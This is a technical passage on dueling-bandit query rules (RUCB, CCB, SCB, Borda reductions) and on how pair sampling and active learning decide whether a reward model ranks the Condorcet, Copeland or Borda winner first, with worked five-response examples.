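Copeland winners belong to the Smith set because each member of the set beats every response outside it, which gives it more wins than any outsider can have. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, every response in the von Neumann winner belongs to the Smith set too. The Borda winner can fall outside the Smith set. In their example with five labellers, X is the Borda winner, but the Smith set contains only Z.

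The Smith set can be too large to be useful. In the five-response matrix it contains all the responses. A belongs because it is the Copeland winner, and any response that beats a member must also belong. C therefore belongs because it beats A, B and E because they beat C, and D because it beats B. E is a member only because of a single 52% win, and the von Neumann winner gives it no weight.

Dudík and colleagues measured how often the Copeland and von Neumann winners agree in data about search engines. They took random subsets of 136 methods for ranking web pages and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information on a broad topic. This gave more than a million preference matrices. Larger subsets were less likely to have a Condorcet winner. The von Neumann winner gave some weight to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the matrices.

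This is a weak form of agreement. The five-response matrix would pass the test because the mix includes A, even though B and C together have two-thirds of the weight. Dudík and colleagues also constructed a matrix in which the same response is both the Copeland and the Borda winner but has no weight in the von Neumann winner. That response beats three of the other four but loses to a mix of three responses.

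The mixes in the search data were small. The vast majority contained one or three ranking methods, fewer than 0.03% contained five, and none contained more. Mixes were also small in Brandl and colleagues' simulated elections, averaging fewer than four options when there were up to 21 to choose from.

Rivest and Shen compared the von Neumann and Borda winners by how many voters preferred each outcome to the other. They simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, placing everyone at random on a sphere and having voters rank candidates by distance. About 64% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. Averaged over all the elections, the share of voters who preferred the von Neumann outcome exceeded the share who preferred the Borda outcome by only 0.25 percentage points. In the five-response matrix, the judge prefers the mix to D 53.3% of the time, a lead of 6.7 points.

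## Which pairs reveal a Condorcet or Copeland winner?

A learner looking for a Condorcet winner should look for lopsided pairs, because one clear defeat rules a response out. The Copeland winner is the response that beats the most others, by any margin, so finding it may require determining which response wins in pairs that split 51–49. In the five-response matrix, five pairs that each need fairly few comparisons show that there is no Condorcet winner. Certifying A as the Copeland winner takes eight pairs and about 57 times as many comparisons.

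### How RUCB looks for a response that beats all others

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) is a query rule that Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) describe in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. It assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. For every pair, RUCB keeps an optimistic estimate of the probability that i beats j, which is the share of comparisons i has won plus a bonus for uncertainty:

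u(i,j) = (wins of i over j) / n(i,j) + √(α ln t / n(i,j)).

Here n(i,j) is the number of times the judge has compared the pair, t is the total number of comparisons so far, and α is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. A pair that the judge has never compared gets an estimate above one half in both directions. The estimate for a response against itself is always one half. Each round has three steps:

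1. Choose a champion. A response is still in the running if its optimistic estimate is at least one half against every other response. RUCB picks one of these at random, except that a response that was once the only one left, and has stayed in the running since, gets half of the picks.
2. Choose the opponent with the highest optimistic estimate of beating the champion.
3. Have the judge compare the two, and update the estimates.

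Suppose that after 1,000 comparisons in total, a response has won 40 of its 100 comparisons with some opponent. With α at 0.51, the bonus is 19 percentage points, so the estimate is 59% and the response remains a candidate. If it had won 160 of 400, the bonus would be 9 points, so the estimate would be 49% and the response would no longer be a candidate.

The bonus grows slowly with t, so a response that has dropped out returns if the judge stops comparing it. In the example, the estimate would rise back above one half by the 10,000th comparison. Keeping a response that wins 40% of the time from returning takes about 350 comparisons by the 1,000th round and about 700 by the millionth.

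If A is the Condorcet winner, every other response eventually has a clear defeat, leaving A as the only possible champion. RUCB then picks the opponent with the highest estimated chance of beating A. Once the estimates for all other responses fall below one half, A's own estimate is the highest, so RUCB compares A with itself, which adds no regret. A growing bonus occasionally lifts another response's estimate back above one half, and RUCB tests that response again, but this happens less and less often.

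RUCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, T. With K responses there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so testing every pair log T times would make regret grow as K² log T. Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB's regret grows as K log T, because it doesn't need to settle most of the pairs between losers.

In an earlier version of the paper, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) tested RUCB on up to 64 methods for ranking web pages, using simulated clicks to decide each comparison. They compared it with Condorcet SAVAGE, which draws pairs at random and drops a response once another clearly beats it. In the long run, RUCB had between a tenth and a fifth of SAVAGE's regret and took about 20% of the time to reach higher accuracy.

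### What RUCB does without a Condorcet winner

Every response in the five-response matrix loses to at least one other. As comparisons accumulate, RUCB finds a clear defeat for each response, so no candidates for champion remain. It then picks a champion at random from all five, and it keeps doing so because further comparisons only confirm the defeats.

For each champion, RUCB mostly chooses the opponent that beats it most often: C for A, A for B, B for C, C for D, and D for E. These five pairs are enough to prove that no Condorcet winner exists, but RUCB has no step for drawing that conclusion. It never settles on comparing one response with itself.

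Regret then has to be measured differently, for example against the share of opponents that the Copeland winner beats. A beats three of its four opponents, or 75%. If the regret of a comparison is the average amount by which the two responses fall short of that share, the five pairs add an average of 0.225 per comparison, or 225,000 for every million comparisons. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) reports this steady growth for RUCB on five web-ranking methods without a Condorcet winner.

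When stopped, RUCB returns the response with the most observed wins. In the five-response matrix that should be A, but only if the observed result for A against D is correct. RUCB rarely compares A with D, because C is a stronger opponent for both. With α at 0.51, the formula implies roughly 900 comparisons of A with D in the first million, far fewer than the about 15,000 that the Hoeffding bound requires.

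### Two ways to certify a Condorcet winner

When a Condorcet winner exists, the learner can identify it by confirming that it beats every other response. The learner can also identify it by elimination, finding at least one defeat for every other response. These defeats don't have to be against the winner.

*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which response W beats X, Y and Z 60% of the time each. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 90% of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons needed to confirm which response wins a pair is one over the square of the win rate's distance from 50%. That is 100 for a 60–40 pair and about 6 for a 90–10 pair. Confirming W's three wins takes 300 comparisons, but the cycle makes W much easier to identify, because confirming one defeat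 each for X, Y and Z takes only about 19.

The saving is smaller if the aim is to keep regret low, because a comparison between two losers shows users two inferior responses. Comparing X with Z adds 0.1 to regret, twice as much as comparing X with W. Komiyama and colleagues prove that, for each loser i, the comparisons with the opponents j that beat it must satisfy

[sum of n(i,j) × d(q(i,j), 1/2) over all such j] ≥ log T,

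at least on average and when T is large. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell the judge's preference from a coin toss. For small gaps it is about twice the gap squared. To minimise regret, a learner should rule out each loser with the opponent that makes this evidence cheapest. In the example, that is still another loser, and the regret is about a ninth of what it would be with W as the opponent.

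Savings like this are rare in real data. In matrices for 16 web-ranking methods, the winner was usually the best opponent, and choosing the best opponent every time changed regret by less than 1.2% on average.

### Searching for a defeat and confirming it

The choice of opponent can matter more when the aim is identification, because every comparison then costs the same. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) work out the price of both proofs in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*. Let δ be the accepted risk of naming the wrong response. Confirming the winner's own wins takes about

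H_cw = log(1/δ) × [sum over rivals i of 1 / (gap of the winner over i)²]

comparisons. A single rival that nearly ties with the winner can dominate this sum.

For the other proof, the learner has to find a strong opponent for each rival and then confirm the defeat. Suppose that s(i) of the K responses beat rival i by a gap of at least g(i). Confirming one such defeat for every rival takes about

H_certify = log(1/δ) × [sum over rivals i of 1 / g(i)²].

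An opponent drawn at random is one of the s(i) strong ones with probability of about s(i)/K. The learner therefore has to try about K/s(i) opponents, with about 1/g(i)² comparisons each, to notice one. The total cost of searching is

H_explore = [sum over rivals i of K / (s(i) × g(i)²)] + log(1/δ) × [the largest of these terms].

The last part is there because the learner must be especially sure that the hardest search has succeeded.

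A rival's worst defeat takes the fewest comparisons to confirm but may be the hardest to find. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, one beats a rival 90% of the time and 50 beat it at least 70% of the time. Finding the single strongest opponent takes about 625 comparisons, and confirming the defeat at a 5% risk takes about 19. Finding any of the 50 takes about 50 comparisons, and confirming the defeat takes about 75. The moderate defeat therefore takes about a fifth as many comparisons overall, not counting the extra comparisons for the hardest search.

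Saad and colleagues give a method whose number of comparisons is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of H_cw and the lowest possible value of H_certify + H_explore. It doesn't require the gaps or the number of strong opponents in advance. In each round, the method scores the remaining candidates and drops the lowest eighth. To score a candidate, it searches all the responses for one that clearly beats the candidate, then measures the margin of defeat with new comparisons. Dropped responses still serve as opponents, because a poor response may beat a particular rival.

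If the score used only the result against the strongest opponent, a winner that nearly ties with one response would score close to one half and might look little better than a loser. The score therefore also includes a low but not extreme result against the remaining candidates, somewhere between the worst eighth and the worst quarter, where the winner's result may still be clearly above one half.

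The lower bounds show that a learner cannot avoid either kind of cost. Even one who knew each rival's strongest opponent would need, on average, at least

(1/4) × log(1/(4δ)) × [sum over rivals i of 1 / (largest gap by which i loses)²]

comparisons. To show that searching is unavoidable too, Saad and colleagues start from any matrix and build another with the same winner. The rivals' defeats of the relevant size are equally numerous, but they may be in different places. On that matrix, every method that keeps its risk of error to δ has a chance of at least δ of needing about H_certify + H_explore comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. The result concerns unlucky runs, and the average can be much lower when δ is very small.

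Under the Bradley-Terry model, searching for each rival's strongest opponent doesn't help, because the winner has the highest score and is therefore that opponent. The learner can do no better than compare the winner with each rival. The search helps when preferences don't follow scores. Suppose A beats B only 51% of the time. If B beats everything else, the learner can rule it out only by detecting its loss to A, which takes 10,000 units. If C beats B 60% of the time, the learner can rule B out with 100 units and leave the near-tie between A and B unsettled.

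In simulations with 64 responses, the new method needed fewer comparisons than MidSearch, which relies on the winner's own wins. Explore–Verify, an older method that looks for strong opponents, was sometimes competitive at that size, but the number of comparisons it needed rose much faster than the new method's as the number of responses grew to 900.

Proof by elimination assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Once every response but one is confirmed to have lost to another, the learner declares the remaining response the winner without checking whether anything beats it. In the five-response matrix, a learner who found that B, C, D and E each lose to some other response would declare A the Condorcet winner, although the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time. Where cycles are possible, the learner should also check whether any response beats the remaining one.

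### Counting wins for a Copeland winner

A Copeland winner can lose to another response, so the learner can exclude a response only by showing that it loses to more opponents than the winner does. Zoghi and colleagues designed two query rules for finding a Copeland winner.

Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) extends RUCB. It keeps a pessimistic estimate for each pair as well as the optimistic one, by subtracting the bonus instead of adding it. Leaving out some random choices, each round works as follows:

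1. For each response, count the opponents that it may still beat, judging by the optimistic estimates. Make a response with the highest count the champion.
2. Set aside the opponents that clearly beat the champion. From the rest, choose the one with the highest optimistic estimate of beating it.
3. Have the judge compare the two, and update the estimates.

CCB differs from RUCB mainly in the second step. RUCB would keep comparing the champion with an opponent that clearly beats it, while CCB counts that defeat once and then compares a pair whose winner is still uncertain. When the champion has no uncertain pairs left, CCB compares it with itself.

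CCB also saves comparisons on weak responses by recording which opponents beat them. If the Copeland winner loses to L opponents, any response with L + 1 clear defeats can be ruled out. For each weak response, CCB keeps a list of L + 1 opponents that clearly beat it and favours them when that response needs another comparison. Regret then grows as K² + K log T, provided that L and the number of tied winners stay small. The K² term does not grow with T, but it can remain the larger term throughout any realistic project. With 30 responses, and ignoring constants, K log T overtakes K² only after about ten trillion comparisons.

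Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) removes the K² term by sampling opponents. It estimates how many others a response beats by drawing an opponent at random, repeating the comparison until the winner is clear, and recording a one for a win or a zero for a loss. This gives every response a noisy score, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can eliminate the low-scoring ones. SCB repeats the search with rapidly growing budgets and uses the rest of each budget to compare the response it found with itself. Its regret grows as K log K log T.

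This works because only a small number of responses can have few losses. Suppose n responses each lose to at most d opponents. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them produces one loss, and the n responses have at most n × d losses in total, so n is at most 2d + 1. For example, when d = 1, at most three responses can have one loss or none, however large the pool is.

SCB can waste comparisons because it settles every pair it draws, including a 51–49 pair between two poor responses that cannot affect the winner. CCB can leave such a pair undecided. On random subsets of 136 web-ranking methods, CCB's regret bound would have been larger by an average factor in the tens of thousands if it had depended on the closest pair overall rather than the closest pair that can affect the winner.

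Zoghi and colleagues ran three experiments:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Five web-ranking methods with no Condorcet winner | CCB had the lowest regret of the six rules tested |
| 500 invented options, with three Copeland winners in a cycle | SCB had much lower regret than CCB |
| Web-ranking methods with a Condorcet winner | CCB did slightly better than RUCB |

The last result suggests that a learner unsure whether a Condorcet winner exists may lose little by using CCB. If one exists, it is also the Copeland winner.

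### The least that a Copeland winner can cost

Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, derive the minimum regret for this target. Their argument considers every set of results that, if reversed, would put another response ahead of the supposed winner. For each such set, the comparisons must satisfy

[sum of n(i,j) × d(q(i,j), 1/2) over the pairs in the set] ≥ log T,

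again on average and for large T. The lower bound on regret is the cheapest way to meet all these conditions at once. If several responses tie for the most wins, the learner has to establish only one of them as a winner.

The evidence adds up across the pairs in each set, so if a response could overtake the winner only through many reversals, no single pair needs many comparisons. When one reversal is enough, all the evidence has to come from that pair, as with A against D in the five-response matrix. Their gap of one percentage point makes d about 0.0002, so the condition requires about 5,000 × log T comparisons, or roughly 69,000 in the first million, while RUCB would make about 900.

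In the matrix with W, X, Y and Z, the two targets require different pairs. A learner who assumes there is a Condorcet winner can identify W from the three 90–10 pairs, without showing W to the judge. A learner looking for a Copeland winner needs the judge to compare W with each of the others, because those three results would also be possible if W lost to all of them. Confirming W's three wins takes 300 units.

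Komiyama and colleagues also propose a rule whose regret matches the lower bound when T is large, and a version that is faster to compute. On random sets of 16 web-ranking methods, the multiplier of log T averaged 670 in the lower bound, 730 for the fast version and 880,000 in the bound for CCB. CCB's regret in practice is much lower than its bound, but the fast version still had less than a third of CCB's regret on 16 methods without a Condorcet winner.

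### The bill for five responses

The table lists every pair in the five-response matrix and the effort each requires, in the same units. The figures are for a learner that already knows which pairs to compare, so they exclude the effort of searching for them.

| Result | Probability | Cost | Needed to show there is no Condorcet winner | Needed to certify A as the Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
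| D beats E | 95% | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| A beats B | 60% | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| B beats C | 60% | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| C beats D | 60% | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| C beats A | 60% | 100 | Yes | No |
| A beats E | 55% | 400 | No | Yes |
| B beats E | 55% | 400 | No | No |
| E beats C | 52% | 2,500 | No | Yes |
| A beats D | 51% | 10,000 | No | Yes |
| D beats B | 51% | 10,000 | No | Yes |
| Total | | | 405 | 23,205 |

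To show that there is no Condorcet winner, the learner needs to confirm one defeat for each response and can choose that response's clearest defeat. All five of these defeats are at least 60–40, and confirming them takes about 405 units in total. By the Hoeffding bound, that is about 600 comparisons if the learner accepts a 5% risk of getting the winner wrong in each pair.

To certify A as the only Copeland winner, the learner has to confirm that A has three wins and that every other response has at least two defeats. It doesn't need to confirm A's loss to C, because three wins are enough once no other response can have more than two. B has exactly two defeats, by A and by D, so the learner can't avoid the 51–49 pair between B and D. Certification takes about 23,200 units, or some 35,000 comparisons, and the two 51–49 pairs account for 20,000 of the units.

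If the developer would accept a tie for first place, they need to find only one defeat for each rival. The total falls to 10,600 units, covering A's three wins and B's win over C. Almost all of those units still go to comparing A with D. Getting that one pair wrong would give D three wins and A two, making D the Copeland winner. After 100 comparisons of A with D, D would be ahead about 38% of the time, and the votes would be tied another 8% of the time.

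The developer may not want to collect enough comparisons for that much precision, since the judge is almost indifferent between A and D. The developer could instead use a version of the Copeland count that treats small gaps as ties. If gaps below three percentage points give each response half a win, A, B and C tie with 2.5 wins each, and D has two.

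## Which pairs reveal a Borda winner, and what does a reward model find?

A learner can find the Borda winner by comparing each response with randomly drawn opponents and keeping the one that wins most often. In the five-response matrix this takes about 816 units of comparison, while certifying the Copeland winner takes about 23,200. Weak responses must stay in the pool of opponents, because the Borda winner may owe its lead to its results against them. Developers who train a reward model on evenly sampled pairs are, in effect, also looking for the Borda winner. A query rule that favours some pairs may lead the reward model to rank the responses differently, even though the judge's preferences are the same.

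### Treating a comparison as a payout

An ordinary bandit algorithm needs a payout from each arm it tries. A comparison doesn't provide one directly, because the value of a win depends on the opponent. Drawing the opponent uniformly at random from the other responses solves this, because the chance that response i wins is then its Borda average. The learner can count a win as a payout of one and a loss as zero, then run any algorithm that finds the arm with the highest average payout. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) calls this the Borda reduction.

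Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, build a ranking algorithm on the same idea. When the aim is only to find the best response, each round works as follows:

1. Compare every response still in the running with an opponent drawn at random from all the others, including those already dropped.
2. Update each response's share of wins and the confidence interval around it.
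3. Drop any response whose share is clearly below the leader's. Stop when the leader is clearly ahead of the runner-up.

The number of comparisons each response needs is one over the square of its Borda gap, up to logarithmic factors. For a losing response, the gap is the winner's average minus its own, and for the winner, it is the lead over the runner-up. In the five-response matrix, D is the winner and C is the runner-up.

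| Response | Borda average | Borda gap (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 58.75% | 6.75 | 219.5 |
| C | 52% | 6.75 | 219.5 |
| A | 51.5% | 7.25 | 190.2 |
| B | 51% | 7.75 | 166.5 |
| E | 36.75% | 22 | 20.7 |
| Total | | | 816.4 |

These units are only roughly the same as those for the Copeland winner, because the learner has to estimate both averages, which takes about twice as many comparisons per response as testing one pair against an even split. Even doubled, the total is less than a tenth of the number needed to find the Copeland winner. The two 51–49 pairs that accounted for most of the Copeland comparisons hardly matter for the Borda winner. If the judge preferred D to A 51% of the time instead of 49%, D's average would rise by only half a percentage point.

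Dropping responses early saves little in this example. A learner that sampled all five equally until it settled the closest gap would need about 1,100 units. Heckel and colleagues show that the saving can be as large as a factor equal to the number of responses, for instance when the averages are evenly spaced.

Choosing opponents more cleverly doesn't help much either, unless the learner knows something about the matrix in advance. Jamieson and colleagues prove that if there are at least four responses and every probability lies between 37.5% and 62.5%, any method with a risk of error δ of at most 15% needs on average at least

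(1/90) × log(1/(2δ)) × [sum over rivals i of 1 / (Borda gap of i)²]

comparisons. The five-response matrix falls outside this range because of D's 95% against E.

The Borda winner can be easier to find in some matrices than in others with the same averages. Suppose there are 100 responses, and the averages of the best two differ by 0.2 points. That difference might come entirely from one opponent, against which their win rates differ by 20 points, or it might be spread over all the opponents. Jamieson and colleagues show that a learner who knew the matrix was of the first kind could quickly discard the weak responses and test the best two against all the others. Ignoring constants, separating the best two would take about 4,900 comparisons in the first kind of matrix and 250,000 in the second.

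Data on web-ranking methods resembled the first kind, so Jamieson and colleagues designed a method that can drop a response if its average is clearly lower than a rival's, or if it does clearly worse than the rival against the few opponents that separate the two most. The second test saves comparisons, but it is safe only if the remaining opponents don't reverse the result.

Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming a Bradley-Terry model, in which each comparison informs every score, reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no probability is close to 0% or 100%. They also tested two algorithms built for score-based preferences on ten-response matrices, replacing some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers. Even small departures from the model made both algorithms fail often, while the ranking algorithm remained reliable. However,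 the score-based algorithms needed fewer comparisons when the judge's preferences were nearly certain, because finding the best response then resembles sorting a list.

### Why weak opponents stay in the pool

In the five-response matrix, D leads only because of its results against E, and without E the Borda winner is C. A learner that stopped comparing other responses with E once E was clearly the worst would therefore pick the wrong winner.

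Jamieson and colleagues think this dependence on the whole pool can be an advantage. In one of their examples, one T-shirt design beats every other 51% of the time. A second beats the first only 49% of the time but beats all the rest every time. They argue that the second design should win, and note that errors in estimating the probabilities are less likely to change this result. The argument is more persuasive when a response beats many others easily than when, like D, it owes its lead to a single weak opponent.

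Comparisons with E add a lot of regret. When the target is the Borda winner, the regret of a comparison is how far the two responses' Borda averages fall below the winner's, averaged over the two. Comparing D with E adds 11 points of regret, while comparing D with C adds about 3.4, but the comparison with E is the one that puts D ahead.

In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) study regret when the preference matrix can change arbitrarily from one comparison to the next, as users' tastes might. They define the winner as the response with the highest Borda average over the whole run. They prove that the best achievable regret grows as K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, for K responses and T comparisons. In the corresponding ordinary bandit problem, it grows only as the square root of T. Over a million comparisons, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and the square root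 of T is 1,000.

The exponent follows from a rough calculation. Suppose the learner makes N comparisons of random pairs, each of which adds a roughly constant amount of regret. The estimated averages are then off by about 1/√N, so relying on them for the rest of the run may add about T/√N more regret. The total, N + T/√N, is smallest when N is around T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, the learner can avoid much of this regret because trying the leading arms also reveals which of them is better.

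Their algorithm draws both responses from the same set of weights, which favour responses that have done well but always leave the others some chance. To correct for this uneven sampling, it counts a win for more if the winner and its opponent were unlikely to be drawn. On average, the corrected results are the same as if it had drawn all pairs with equal probability.

When one response's average stays ahead of the others by at least a fixed gap, Saha and colleagues get a regret of about K divided by the gap squared. In ordinary bandits, the regret is only about K divided by the gap. With D's lead of 6.75 percentage points as the gap, the first figure is about 15 times the second.

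### The target hidden in a reward model

The training method, not the developer, usually determines whether a reward model favors the Condorcet, Copeland or Borda winner. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda averages if the training pairs are drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

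The reason lies in how training sets the scores. Let n(i,j) be the number of times the judge compared i with j, and m(i,j) the probability that the reward model predicts for i over j. Without regularization, training adjusts the scores until, for every response i,

[sum of n(i,j) × q(i,j) over j] = [sum of n(i,j) × m(i,j) over j].

The left side is the number of comparisons i should win according to the judge's true preferences, and the right side is the number the reward model predicts. If all pairs are equally common, each response's average predicted win rate therefore equals its Borda average. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the response with the highest Borda average has the highest score.

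A reward model trained this way on the five-response matrix would rank D first. One trained on the cycle of Condorcet's three voters would give all three responses the same score.

The theorem applies to any mixture of preferences that differ because of information the reward model isn't given. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this information "hidden context". It may be the annotator's identity, the criterion an annotator used on a particular day, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful response.

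One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, but most users are from high-income families and prefer other content. If 80% of users are from high-income families, the response about the grant wins only 20% of its comparisons, however much it would help low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

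Borda averages also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by voting for C over B, despite preferring B to C.

The pool of opponents is less clearly defined for an LLM than for an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that voters choose among separate candidates, whereas an LLM can produce a vast range of related outputs and changes as developers collect more data. A reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks a response by how well it does against the responses the current LLM tends to write, so further training can change the Borda winner even if the judge stays the same.

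### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

The Borda result depends on sampling the pairs equally. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case. Training minimises the average mismatch between the judge's true preferences and the reward model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores fits every compared pair exactly, the weights don't affect the predictions for those pairs once there is enough data. Otherwise, some predictions must be wrong, and the errors are larger on the pairs that appear less often.

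Xing derives a simpler version for weak preferences, where the reward model approximately minimises the weighted squared error in the log-odds. This amounts to projecting the judge's preferences onto those that scores can represent. The projection discards the cyclic part of the preferences, but the weights determine what counts as cyclic.

In Xing's example, the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, all in the same small unit. If the unit is 0.1, the judge prefers A to each of the others 52.5% of the time and B to C about 62% of the time. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner. But when all pairs are sampled equally, the reward model ranks B first, two-thirds of a unit ahead of A. B also has the higher Borda average, about 54.9% compared with 52.5% for A.

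Now suppose the judge compares A with B w times as often as each of the other pairs. The reward model then minimises

w × [1 − (r(A) − r(B))]² + [1 − (r(A) − r(C))]² + [5 − (r(B) − r(C))]².

Solving for the scores gives A a lead over B of (w − 2)/(w + 0.5). A scores below B when w is less than 2, ties with B when w is 2, and scores above B when w is greater than 2. Changing the frequency of the other pairs also affects the result.

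| How often the judge compares each pair | Lead of A over B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | −0.67 | B |
| A–B twice as often as the others | 0 | A and B tie |
| A–B four times as often as the others | 0.44 | A |
| A–B and A–C four times as often as B–C | 0.17 | A |
| B–C four times as often as the others | −1.22 | B |
| A–C and B–C equally, A–B never | −4 | B |
| A–B and A–C equally, B–C never | 1 | A |

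The last two rows contain no loop, so the scores fit the data perfectly. A developer who checked only how well the reward model predicted its training comparisons would have no reason to doubt either ranking.

A full cycle makes the ranking even more arbitrary. With Condorcet's three voters, doubling the comparisons of A with B puts A first, C second and B last. The reward model then predicts that A beats C about 53% of the time, although C beats A two times in three. Doubling the comparisons of B with C instead would put B first. When the three preferences are equally strong and one pair appears more often than the other two, which are equally common, the winner of that pair ranks first and the loser last.

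Xing's example is deliberately extreme. The cyclic part makes up about 31% of the squared log-odds when the pairs are equally common, compared with 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes, and some of that 4.2% was noise. With a cyclic part as small as Arena's, changing how often each pair is sampled should reverse the order only of responses with similar scores, which are also the ones a developer must choose between to find the best.

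The developer can restore the Borda target by weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, much as Saha and colleagues do in their algorithm. A rare pair then has as much influence as a common one. But the rare pair's result is noisier because it rests on fewer votes, and weighting cannot make up for pairs the judge has never compared.

### What active learning does to the target

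Active learning means using the results so far to decide which comparisons to collect next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the task as designing an experiment in stages, choosing each comparison to improve the reward model as much as possible. Most of the methods assume that a true set of scores exists, in which case the choice of comparisons affects how fast the reward model learns, but if the preferences are partly cyclic, that choice can also affect which scores it learns.

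One group of methods chooses the comparisons that will reduce uncertainty most. InfoMax, one of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested, picks the pair with the widest confidence interval around its predicted result. D-optimal design picks the set of pairs that minimises the joint uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, by maximising the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much the data reveal about the parameters. G-optimal design minimises the uncertainty of the least certain prediction.

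In Xing's example, where preferences are weak and each response has its own score, D-optimal and G-optimal design both sample the three pairs equally, so they keep the Borda ranking, with B first. This can fail when scores depend on features that many responses share, because the designs then favour pairs whose features differ in informative ways and may not sample all pairs equally.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, 2024) applies active learning to the choice of prompts as well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a shortfall that doesn't shrink. This is a good reason to favour some prompts over others, and doing so need not change the Borda target, because a developer can still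 draw random pairs of responses within each prompt.

Uncertainty sampling instead picks the pairs on which the reward model is least confident about which response the judge will prefer (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). Zhao and Jun argue for focusing on such near-ties in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). Whether a pair's winner is known depends on whether the confidence interval for the prediction includes an even split, not on how wide the interval is. Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of the score difference and tries to minimise the largest ratio. In their experiments, it needed fewer comparisons than existing methods.

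In Xing's example, uncertainty sampling changes the winner. After a few comparisons spread equally across the pairs, A and B have the closest scores, so the method keeps choosing that pair. They remain the closest pair as A overtakes B and A's lead approaches its true value of one unit. The reward model therefore ends up ranking A, the Condorcet winner, first instead of B, the Borda winner.

Zhao and Jun's approach may stop earlier, because it can stop sampling a pair once the winner seems clear. If the first round of equal sampling is large enough to put B clearly ahead, the method won't sample the pair again, and B stays first. The final ranking can therefore depend on the size of that first round.

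Rules designed to find the best response have a similar effect. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible sets of scores and compares the top response from each. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case result and compares it with the response that produces that worst case. In Xing's example, both would mostly compare A with B, which again favours A.

The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced do the opposite. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) takes the top response from one plausible set of scores and the bottom response from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose scores could plausibly differ the most. Both would mostly compare B with C, and B's lead over A would grow from 0.67 towards 1.5.

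The table shows where each kind of rule would lead after many comparisons, starting from equal sampling. The last column is for three responses in a cycle of equally strong preferences.

| Pair chosen next | Examples | Xing's example | Equal three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, at random | Random sampling | B leads A by 0.67 | All three tie |
| The one with the most uncertain prediction | InfoMax, D-optimal and G-optimal design | B leads A by about 0.67 | All three nearly tie |
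| The one predicted to be closest | Uncertainty sampling | A's lead over B approaches 1 | All three nearly tie |
| The two strongest contenders | Double Thompson sampling, MaxMinLCB | A's lead over B approaches 1 | Nearly tied, with a changing leader |
| The one with the largest predicted gap | DRTS, DeltaUCB | B's lead over A approaches 1.5 | An early leader pulls away |

In the cycle, some rules correct an imbalance and others reinforce it. Suppose A is slightly ahead because the judge has compared A and B more often than the other pairs. A and B now have the largest predicted gap, and C lies between them. Uncertainty sampling will select comparisons with C, which restores the balance. A rule that favors large gaps will select A and B again, which increases A's lead and makes the rule still more likely to choose the same pair. It may rarely select A and C, the comparison that A would lose.

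These results come from arithmetic on three responses, and real data are more complicated. Melikidze and colleagues collected only one comparison per prompt, so no loop could form among the responses to a single prompt. A loop could form only among kinds of response, such as brief, warm and detailed answers, where the reward model treats each kind alike across prompts. They also designed their large-gap rules to produce useful training pairs, not to decide which response is best.

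The reward model's uncertainty would not reveal whether the judge's preferences are cyclic. Melikidze and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by training several small networks and measuring how much their scores differed. Each network gives every response a single score, so even with cyclic preferences, enough data from the same pairs should make the networks' scores converge on the same compromise and differ little.

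The statistical survey describes methods that choose the annotator along with the comparison, since some annotators' answers are more informative than others'. But if annotators have different preferences, choosing some of them more often changes the preference matrix. For example, a rule that selected the first of Condorcet's three voters more often than the other two would estimate the preferences of a different group, one in which that voter has more weight.

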